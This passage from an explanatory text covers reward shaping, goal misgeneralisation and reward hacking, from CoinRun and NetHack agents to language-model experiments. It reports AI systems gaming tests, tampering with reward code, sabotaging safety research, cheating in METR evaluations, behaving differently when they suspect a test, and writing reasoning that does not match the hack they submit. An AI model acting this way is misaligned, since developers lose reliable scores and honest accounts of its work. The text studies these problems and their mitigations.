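In general, the bonus doesn't change which action is best in a state, because it lowers the long-run value of every action there by the same amount, Φ(*s*). Ng and colleagues also show that unless the designer knows more about the environment, only bonuses of this form are sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

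The theorem holds for any potentials, so a poor choice of potentials may slow learning but can't change which policy is best. The ideal potential is the value of each state. Marklund and colleagues' robot goes wrong because it receives value as a reward at every step it stays in the corridor. If the designer used the same values as potentials, staying there would leave the potential unchanged and so bring no bonus, and the robot would still lose 1 per step.

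### What potentials can't fix

Keeping the optimal policies unchanged doesn't help if the original reward was wrong. The designer also has to know which part of the reward is guidance. If she learns the reward from people's choices, that reward may already mix means and ends, and adding potentials won't separate them.

Potentials don't help every limited agent either. They can help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because they estimate how good the furthest place it can foresee is. But the forgetful bird already planned without limit, using a wrong model of where worms appear. Potentials based on what it observes would not change which plan is best under that model, so it would still wait in the wrong corridor.

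The effect of potentials can also fade. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners such as the box-opening agent, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is, which experience gradually corrects. Singh and colleagues point out that in the world where food comes late, a bonus for opening boxes is useful only if it lasts until the food arrives.

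A designer who needs the bonus to last may therefore have to use one that changes which policy is best, and give up Ng and colleagues' guarantee. She can still look for loops, like the bicycle's circle, in which the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. In a large environment, she may miss some that the agent later finds.

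## Why do artificial agents trained on a correct reward sometimes pursue another goal?

An agent can learn a different goal from the one its designer intended, even if the reward scores every situation exactly as she would. This can happen when pursuing a similar goal earns the same reward throughout training.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem, which it calls goal misgeneralisation, from mistakes in the reward itself. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It is called reward misspecification when the faulty goal takes the form of a reward signal.

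A designer can often tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralised goal by how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between an incorrect specification and one that leaves too much undetermined.

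*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that particular cases can be hard to classify. The rat in the box with the lamps, which learned to press left while the red lamp always hung there, shows one reason. The designer may have wired the food dispenser to whichever lever is under the red lamp or, to save effort, just to the left lever. Training is the same under either wiring because the red lamp is always on the left, and the rat keeps pressing left when she swaps the lamps. If the dispenser follows the lamp, the rat then earns nothing and has misgeneralised from a correct reward. If the dispenser follows the left lever, the rat still earns every pellet and the reward was misspecified.

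### Rewards that depend on a misleading picture

A reward depends on a record of what happened, and that record can leave out what the designer cares about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them. In three of these, the encoding of the situation gave the agent a different task from the one intended.

One agent had to learn to grasp objects with a robotic claw. Its reward came from a person's choices between pairs of video clips, which showed the scene from a single angle. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

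Another agent played the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which progress can take tens of thousands of actions. To encourage exploration, its designer, Whidden, stored shrunken screen images and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen was different enough from all of them. Engineers call this an intrinsic reward, although here the designer defined and delivered it. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where water, flowers and passing characters moved on the screen. Their movements kept producing new combinations of pixels, each of which earned a reward.

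Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty. Suppose a swaying flower changes the image by 3 units and an unfamiliar street changes it by 20. A threshold of 2 would reward the agent for seeing either, while a threshold of 10 would reward it only for the street. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the problem would also have disappeared if the agent had observed objects, such as "flowers", instead of pixels. But the reward would have to compare objects too, or the agent would still be rewarded for watching the flowers sway.

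Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game *NetHack* who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded on 40% of attempts, more than any earlier method, but it never left the first level. Instead, it looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changed its appearance at each step. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent, so it counted this as a success.

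The claw's camera and the *NetHack* reward merged situations that the designers distinguished. The camera could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one, and the reward treated a hallucination as the Oracle. The *Pokémon* reward instead split one familiar street into endless new ones. Rats and pigeons merged and split situations in the same two ways, but in these three artificial cases the mismatch was in the designers' own measurements, and the agents performed well according to the rewards they received.

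These are anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues chose because they were surprising, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the *NetHack* case suggests that a reward can look sound only because no agent has yet been good enough to exploit it. Earlier agents trained on the same task hadn't found the hallucination exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly.

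### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a correct reward. It takes place in CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe and colleagues created for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin provides the only reward. A program can generate as many different levels as the researchers need.

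Langosco and colleagues saw that, in the game, an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the right-hand end of the level will behave identically as long as the coin is at the end. They trained a neural network on such levels, giving it the screen's pixels as observations and a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent became good at reaching the end of the level.

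They then placed the coin in a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its skills carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal was to move right. The reward was correct, since the agent received it for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was.

The success rate alone can hide this, because an agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It didn't seek out the coin, and it continued right past it.

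Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end of its training levels. So the coin may have slightly influenced the agent's behavior.

They also trained agents on sets of levels where some of the coins were in random places. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and raising that share helped further. If an agent that ignored the coin still hit about 55% of the moved coins by accident, it would have missed about 45% of the coins in 2% of the levels, losing only roughly 1% of its possible reward. The shared representation was worth about 5% to Song's rats, and most of them never adopted it, so the amount of reward at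 stake can't be the only thing that matters.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In the test, the agent went for coins anywhere in the level. Training therefore doesn't have to include every position the coin might take, as long as going to the end fails often enough.

How often the goal must appear away from its usual place during training seems to depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still navigated by location. It relied on the cheese itself only once the region was quite large.

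### Is "move right" really a goal?

An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing another goal, or it might simply be failing, without any goal. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed rule with no reward behind it. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

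This definition was tested on a small grid, where the probabilities could be calculated. One policy reliably went to where the goal had been during training, and the probability that its path was goal-directed was 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a series of moves and got stuck when it started from a different square. The probability for its path was only about 0.07. The method isn't practical for something as large as CoinRun because there are too many possible rewards.

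The CoinRun agent's movement to the right doesn't fully settle which goal it has. It could have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin instead of just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

Two parts of the same system learned different goals. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and were highest when the character stood next to the wall, just before it passed through. The critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, while the actor, which learns from the critic, had learned to move right, and the coin had little effect on either.

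### Why the coin lost

As with the lamps, both goals earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Which goal the agent learned depended instead on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit its experience equally well.

An invented example shows how small a bias is enough. An agent can go left or right, and its tendency to go right is

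tendency = *w*₁ × direction + *w*₂ × coin

The direction signal is always 1. The coin signal is weaker, perhaps because a coin takes up few pixels. It is 0.2 when the coin is on the right and −0.2 when it is on the left. The chance of going right is 1 / (1 + *e*^−tendency). Both weights start at 0, and each rewarded move to the right raises each weight in proportion to its signal.

While the coin stays on the right, *w*₂ is one fifth of *w*₁. When *w*₁ reaches 5, *w*₂ is 1 and the tendency is 5 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the agent goes right and gets the coin 99.5% of the time. If the designer then moves the coin to the left, the tendency falls only to 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, so the agent still goes right 99.2% of the time and almost never gets the coin.

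If the coin signal instead has strength 1 and the direction signal 0.2, the agent does exactly as well in training, with the same tendency of 5.2. But when the coin moves to the left, the tendency becomes 0.2 − 5 = −4.8, and the agent follows the coin 99.2% of the time. Only the relative strength of the two signals has changed, since the reward and the training levels are the same as before.

Nobody can yet predict reliably which goal a neural network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that come up more often than the real goal. In one of their tests, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape.

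Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Like the robot that never left the corridor, the agent treated a means as an end, but here the designer had never rewarded the means.

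### Does an agent want its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent without generally becoming what the agent pursues. He rejects the assumption that an agent pursuing another goal wants reward and is mistaken about where to find it.

His argument starts from how common training methods use the reward. In a simple version, the program adjusts the policy after each action like this:

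change in policy = learning rate × reward × (the adjustment that makes this action more likely)

The reward determines how much training adjusts the policy, but in many systems the policy never receives the reward as an input. A large reward strengthens whatever processing led to the action, even if that processing had nothing to do with reward. For example, the formula for the toy agent above has a term for direction and a term for the coin, but none for reward.

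Turner imagines someone training a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens processing such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Once the robot is clever enough to understand what the button does, it could seize the button and press it, but Turner asks why it would. Training has strengthened its concern with rubbish, and no thought about the button has ever led to reward.

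The CoinRun results fit this account well. The critic is trained to predict reward, yet even it responded to the wall. If the component trained to predict reward can learn something else, there is little reason to assume that the actor must pursue reward.

But Turner's argument is about agents whose policies training has shaped directly, and it is much weaker for agents that plan with an explicit reward. Such an agent calculates how much reward each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the most, as the simulated bird did when it planned its route to the worms, so reward is literally what it optimises.

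A further objection is that seeking reward is the one goal that training never penalizes. An agent that pursues a proxy loses reward whenever the proxy and the reward diverge, so more varied training rules out more proxies. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne develop a related argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going and a camera that reads this number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. An advanced agent would have reason to test which it is, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera.

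Turner can reply that this assumes an agent that already plans for reward and reasons about its source. A policy that has learned to pick up rubbish may never try the paper, and training can't strengthen an action the policy never tries. This is a good reply for simple agents but less reassuring for agents that explore widely, since the *NetHack* agent found its way to eating a yellow mold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also gives some evidence of agents interfering with rewards directly. It describes language models that learned minor ways of gaming their training and then occasionally tampered with the code that set their reward. This is consistent with Turner's account too, because training had already rewarded the models for gaming.

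Turner seems right that nobody should infer an agent's goal from its reward. But his argument doesn't show that capable agents will avoid seeking reward, because getting reward is one of the goals that fit the training. Whether an agent learns that goal depends on the same biases that determine whether it learns to pursue the coin or the wall.

### Training on the levels where a proxy fails

A designer can't easily choose a learner's biases, but she can make a proxy goal more costly during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by changing what training tries to achieve. Normally, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels. They look instead for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where

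regret in a level = the best expected reward possible in that level − the policy's expected reward there

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner (99%) | Reward, cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average reward | Largest regret |
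|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese, but sometimes gets lost | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In practice, training rarely finds the best policy. If it only has to come within 0.02 of the highest average reward, it may stop at any of the three policies. Going to the corner even earns a higher average reward than looking for the cheese and sometimes getting lost. Maximum regret counts rare levels in full, so if training instead has to come within 0.02 of the smallest maximum regret, it can't stop at the policy that goes to the corner, which has a maximum regret of 1.

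Maximising the reward in the worst level doesn't work if one level is impossible. If walls surround the cheese in one level, every policy gets 0 there, so every policy has the same worst reward, and training doesn't favour one that looks for cheese. The regret in that level is also 0 for every policy, because no policy could have done better, so the worst-case regret still reflects failures in other levels.

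Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this comparison. Let rewards add up to between 0 and 1 per level, let *α* be the share of training levels in which the proxy can fail badly, and let *ε* be how far below the best average reward training may stop. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training may stop at some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, because that policy loses at most 1 per level in a share *α* of the levels, and so at most *ε* on average. After training, the policy can still do very badly. If it loses more than *C* in each level where the proxy fails, and such levels make up a share *β* of those the agent then meets, its average reward is more than *βC* below the best. In the maze, if *C* is 0.9 and the cheese is always away from the corner, *β* is 1 and the policy loses more than 0.9 on average.

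For minimax regret, they prove that any policy whose maximum regret is within *ε* of the smallest possible is also within *ε* of the highest possible average reward on any mixture of the levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could do as well as possible in all of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within *ε* of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, and so in any mixture.

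The guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe everything that matters. The rat that can't see colour, for example, can't get its largest regret below 0.5 when the red lamp may be on either side. Training may then leave in place a proxy that produces a regret of 0.4 in some other situation, because correcting it wouldn't reduce the maximum.

### What happened in the mazes

In practice, a program called the adversary has to find the levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. The other also makes slightly changed copies of those levels. The researchers compared both with ordinary training on randomly chosen levels.

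One experiment used three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so an agent might learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. The third had keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in levels where hoarding keys fails. The share of levels in which the proxy goal (the corner, the dish or the keys) could fail ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

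With the cheese in the corner and with the keys, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. With the dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on for other tasks. When the cheese was in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% of such levels, and some worked with less. When regret was calculated exactly, the adversary that could change levels prevented agents from pursuing the proxy in all three mazes at every share above zero.

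Those exact calculations came from a program that solved each maze, but a designer usually can't solve a real task this way. A more practical method estimates regret as the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its recent average there. This worked badly with the keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary then ignores the level the agent needs. With these estimates, the adversary that could change levels did worse than ordinary training.

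The methods also failed when the revealing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. If there were none, an adversary that only stored levels couldn't find any, but one that could move the cheese could create them. Agents trained with the second kind learned the right goal even though every original level had the cheese in the corner. So the designer doesn't need to know which proxy the agent might learn, but she does need a way to produce levels where that proxy fails.

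Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on the reward being correct in those unusual levels. If it isn't, minimax regret could make the agent's behavior worse. Suppose the *NetHack* agent had been searching for the Oracle as intended, often dying on the way. In a level with a yellow mold, eating the mold might have earned the reward more reliably, so the agent would have had high regret there. The adversary would then have kept choosing such levels until the agent learned to eat the mold.

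## What do language models take their training task to be?

The agents in the mazes learned what to do only from their rewards. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, also gets a written description of each task. The description and the reward can conflict, and the model learns from both.

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, and often train it further by reinforcement. On a coding task, the model receives a prompt such as "fix the program" and makes several attempts, and another program scores each one by running tests. A common method compares the attempts with one another. In a simple version,

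advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four attempts passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

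This calculation does not include the words "fix the program". Training strengthens whatever the passing attempt did, whether it repaired the fault or made the program recognise the test and print the expected answer. Once all four attempts pass by this trick, every advantage is 0 and the model stops learning from the task.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi language model, describes coding agents that had to fix a bug using a bug report and a copy of the code. Some found a published fix elsewhere and based their own on it, a kind of trick engineers call reward hacking. They passed the tests without showing that they could work out the fix themselves.

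When a hack scores well, the problem is a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralisation. But what a model learns from such a reward can depend on how the prompt describes the task.

### The same answers to different requests

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2025 experiment that kept the answers the same and changed only the request. In the main version, researchers trained models to imitate code with security holes that users hadn't asked for. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. In the control version, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version behaved well on the usual test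 questions.

Two papers published in October 2025 describe inoculation prompting, a technique based on the same idea. The developer requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, and leaves the request out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. With no added instruction in the training prompts, the model learned both habits. When the prompts told it that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

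They then trained models on three sets of answers that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, when prompted without the instruction.

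Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller models on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that just returned the right answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for programs that would pass only that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than after training without that instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it performed better than it had before training, probably because the hacked programs still taught it how to write Python and follow instructions.

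Another of their experiments works like the box with the lamps. Llama 3 8B had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2, so the model could rely on the mention and ignore the reviewer's opinion. The researchers then reversed the pattern. Without inoculation, the model lost accuracy. With inoculation, where the training prompts described the pattern, it avoided most of that loss in the best case. An unrelated instruction about shoe size helped much less.

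Both papers studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers that someone supplies. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their models learned to hack coding tasks, and then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, though it didn't stop the hacking. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

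### Attempts to repeat the result

Two teams have repeated Anthropic's experiment with models that anyone can download, and they got different results from the prompts.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, using prompts that described the available hacks and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to hack under most training settings, so the reward affected their behavior more than the instruction did. Broader misalignment was inconsistent. Even in the worst of these runs, the models gave misaligned responses only 4.0 to 6.4% of the time, averaged over the tests.

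The team also trained one Olmo model six times, each with a different prompt wording. It learned to hack every time, and soonest when prompted to hack. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest with the inoculating prompts. This is only weak evidence against the technique, because each wording had a single run and the training setting may have limited how much misalignment could emerge.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by hacking the tests, either hard-coding the expected results or ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where it learned to hack, it eventually did so almost every time, and broad misalignment rose with the hacking. When told in the prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour, the model hacked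 just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. This agrees with Anthropic's result, though it comes from one model and one set of problems.

### A different task or just a cue?

One explanation is that the instruction changes what the model understands the developer to have asked for. Hacking works against the developer if the model was told to fix the program, but not if it was told to hack. Feher da Silva and Hare had a similar aim when they changed the instructions given to people doing the two-stage task.

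The other explanation is that the behaviour comes to depend on the training prompt, whatever the prompt means. A rat that has pressed a lever only while a buzzer sounds may press less in silence, even though the buzzer gave it no information about the lever. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization.

The explanations make different predictions:

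| What the researcher does | If the model learns what was asked | If the behaviour is tied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with an irrelevant instruction | Little protection | About as much protection |
| Restores the training instruction in a test | The model does what it says, with no wider misalignment | Wider misalignment returns |
| Tests with similar wording but the opposite meaning | No misalignment | Some misalignment |

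Most of the results with irrelevant instructions favour the first explanation. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that four instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse than instructions that asked for hacking. Tan's models also went on writing insecure code without the instruction, which should have stopped if training had tied everything to the prompt.

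But Riché and Warncke found that a fixed, arbitrary prompt can also keep a habit from spreading to prompts without it. When they varied the wording of the inoculating instruction, both wanted and unwanted habits spread more. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the technique's success, but they can't say how much, because it depends heavily on the set-up.

Restoring the training instruction gives mixed results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. This fits both explanations, since a model that hacks only on request would do the same. Broader misalignment is more informative. Dubiński and colleagues took the models trained on requested insecure code and wrapped the usual test questions in a similar classroom request. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, so the kind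 of request that had made the code innocent in training set off bad answers about other things. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, however, suggests that an inoculating instruction is more than a cue for misaligned behavior. It tested three models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculating instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3%, and some of the protection remained when the instruction was present in the test. If the instruction were only a cue, its presence in the test should have brought all of the misalignment back.

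The first explanation has more trouble accounting for how models respond to opposite instructions. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner. Given a particular formatting request, the trained models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. When the training prompts told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, seven of ten trained models later gave that name at most 1% of the time without that instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, which might count as obedience. But some of the models also gave the name at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Those models seem to have learned to respond to the wording regardless of what it asked for.

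The effect is weaker when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly when instructed to. After training on answers written by another model, it gave misaligned responses to 21.6% of unrelated questions when given the exact instruction again. After training on its own answers, the figure was 11.6%. In that case, instructions with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect.

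Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help, perhaps because it records that the user wanted a wrong answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the restored instruction was 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3.1% with it. But it was 6.3% when the researchers had a model reason before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. Most of the drop therefore can't come from the content of the reasoning.

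### Less to learn

Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which the meaning of the instruction matters but the model needn't form any belief about what its developer wants. A model changes less when an answer is less surprising. Suppose it can answer only in Spanish or English, and gives Spanish with probability *p*. In a simple model, each Spanish training example raises its preference for Spanish by

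learning rate × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.01, the second factor is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises *p* to 0.95, the factor falls to 0.05, which removes most of the pressure to change.

This predicts that instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training will protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, yet all of them helped, which the simple version of this explanation doesn't account for.

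In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the technique, a member of that project says the original theory was that the instructions worked by matching what training rewarded. The commenter now thinks they work by making the model behave worse than the training answers, so that training doesn't strengthen a bad character. This would explain why telling a model that it is evil works even when the answers only express odd musical tastes and the instruction is therefore a false description of the task.

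The mechanism may also affect how precise an instruction has to be. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues got their best results from quite specific ones. To write a specific instruction, the developer has to know in advance how the model will hack.

Jose and Stastny tested more directly whether the model's beliefs about hacking matter. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended it in debates. When these models learned to hack, they became more misaligned than hackers that had never seen the documents, so a favourable account of the task was not enough to make learning to hack harmless. Their runs scored 0.37 to 0.55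 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

Inoculating instructions in the prompt still generally worked on these models, although one wording was unreliable. The belief the models professed did not have the same effect. It may have been too shallow, since the documents were a tiny amount of text compared with what the models had been trained on before. The documents may also have strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct by discussing both. In a separate test, documents that linked hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning led the model to adopt that style after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny infer that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

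Neither explanation accounts for all of these results, and how much each explains seems to vary with the model and the training. Even where the first explanation holds, a model that stops misbehaving hasn't necessarily learned the intended task. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that had learned to agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. Inoculation rarely led them to correct the user and give the right answer.

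*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method meant to keep the instruction linked to the scoring. Each training prompt includes a label stating how the answer will be evaluated, so the model can learn what weak checking rewards and still respond differently when a label specifies stricter checking. So far the method has had only two small trials.

### When the task looks like a test

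A model may also take a task to be a test of the model itself, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The designer of a test usually wants it to stand in for ordinary use. A model that distinguishes the two treats the designer's one situation as two, much as an animal may treat the sudden end of a series of shocks as a new and safe state.

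Golechha and colleagues looked for such a split by adding phrases to the prompts of a misaligned Olmo model. Phrases suggesting that the model was being tested reduced its misalignment more than phrases telling it to behave well. But in a model that had never learned to hack, the phrases about testing slightly increased misalignment. The researchers had little confidence in either result because the differences were small and they tested only two models.

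Cheating creates a related problem for anyone who measures what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated, as R&D World reports. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

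| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in four and failing in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the cheating attempts are excluded. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first counting rule and within it under the other two.

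METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. The standard rule measures how often the model did what the designer wanted, which is sensible. But a model that cheats may have taken its task to be getting a pass, so its attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the intended task. Discarding the attempt avoids drawing a conclusion about ability from it, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative.

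In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence of how they understand the task. When Golechha and colleagues told their misaligned model that it was in a test, some of its reasoning mentioned this, and every response with such reasoning counted as aligned. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so when researchers measure evaluation awareness from written reasoning, a rise may mean that the model notices tests more often or only that it writes about them more often.

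The reasoning can also describe a different task from the one the model performs. In several of Golechha and colleagues' training runs, models worked on a genuine solution in their reasoning and then submitted a hack, even though the prompts had told them that their reasoning must match their answers. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was trying to fix the program. The mismatch was more common when training penalised a model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour, although the researchers compared too few runs to be sure of the cause.

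## How can a designer specify an objective to an agent that uses different concepts?

A designer can tell an agent what she wants through a prompt or a reward formula, but both use her own concepts. If she rewards a robot for keeping the kitchen clean, something in the robot's model of the world has to correspond to "clean", and a model learned from camera images may contain nothing that does. It might instead have a variable for shiny surfaces that matches her idea of clean in every kitchen she has tested but fails in one with matt worktops.

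### Carrying a goal into a new model

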